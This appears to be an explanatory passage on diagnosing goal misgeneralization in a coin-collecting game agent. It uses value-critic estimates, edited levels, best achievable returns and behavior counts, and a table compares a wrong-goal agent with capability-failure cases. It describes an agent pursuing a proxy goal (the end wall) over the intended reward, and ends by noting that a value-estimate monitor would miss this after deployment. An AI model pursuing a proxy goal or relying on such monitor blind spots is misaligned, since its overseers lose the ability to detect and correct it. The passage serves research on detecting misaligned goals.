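The developers first freeze the agent and test the critic on fresh levels of the kind used in training. Over 1,000 levels, the agent gets the coin 95% of the time, after about 100 steps, so its average return is 8.6. Converted back into points, the critic's average estimate at the start is 8.7. The developers should also compare estimates with returns separately for easy and hard levels, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If the critic fails this test, its estimates in levels unlike those used in training mean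 little, and the developers can examine the agent's behavior directly.

Next they run the agent in 1,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The agent gets the coin in 55% of them, after about 50 steps, for an average return of 5.2. Its average value estimate at the start of a level is still 8.7, which is 3.5 too high. Each return is either 0 or about 9.5, so the average over 1,000 levels is uncertain by about 0.15. With ten levels it would be uncertain by about 1.5, and a gap of 3.5 would be much less convincing.

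The start of a level may look the same as it did in training, so even an excellent critic could make this error there. The developers therefore repeat the measurement at places where the change is visible. At the end wall, with the coin left behind, the estimate is 9.8 and the average return is 0. They need to compare the estimate with whole returns, because if the agent stands at the wall and the estimate stays at 9.8, the one-step error is 0 + 0.999 × 9.8 − 9.8, or about −0.01, which is easy to miss.

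The developers then edit one feature at a time, as Naderi and colleagues did in Crafter, and let the agent play on from each edited state. Removing the coin from beside the wall lowers the estimate from 9.9 to 9.8 and the return from 9.9 to 0. Removing the wall and leaving the coin lowers the estimate from 9.9 to 6.1 and leaves the return at 9.9. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the wall, even though the reward depends on the coin. Edited images can be strange in unintended ways, so the developers should also look for natural levels with the same combinations of features.

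So far the researchers have learned what the critic relies on, but little about the agent's goal. To learn more about the goal, they need the best achievable return, which they might compute with a path-finding program or estimate by training a second agent on the random-coin levels. If that return averages 9.5, the agent falls 4.3 points short even though the coins were reachable.

Finally, they watch what the agent does in the 450 levels where it misses the coin. In 400 of them it dodges every obstacle and runs to the end, and in the other 50 it dies on the way. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same estimates:

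| Measured in 1,000 new levels | Agent that runs past coins | Agent confused by changed contrast | Agent in levels without coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate at the start | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Average return | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Best achievable return | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Levels without a coin collected in which the agent reaches the end | 89% | 4% | 95% |
| What the measurements support | Wrong goal | Capability failure | Nothing about the goal |

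The estimate has the largest error for the agent in levels without coins, where there is no evidence of a wrong goal. Even for the agent that runs past coins, the measurements don't yet show whether it is pursuing the wall, the right-hand side or something else. The developers can find out by separating these possible goals in further levels, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall, or by offering the agent pairs of objects, as Brown and Young did. They can also check, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, whether the agent scores well on the suspected proxy goal. A high score would make incompetence an unlikely explanation.

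The order of the checks matters less when time is short. Developers could detect the wrong goal without the critic, from the best achievable return and the agent's behavior. The critic mainly helps them choose which levels to examine, and it can do that only where they also record the intended reward. Once the agent is in use and nobody is counting the coins it collects, the estimate at the start of a level remains 8.7, so a monitor that waited for it to fall would raise no alarm.
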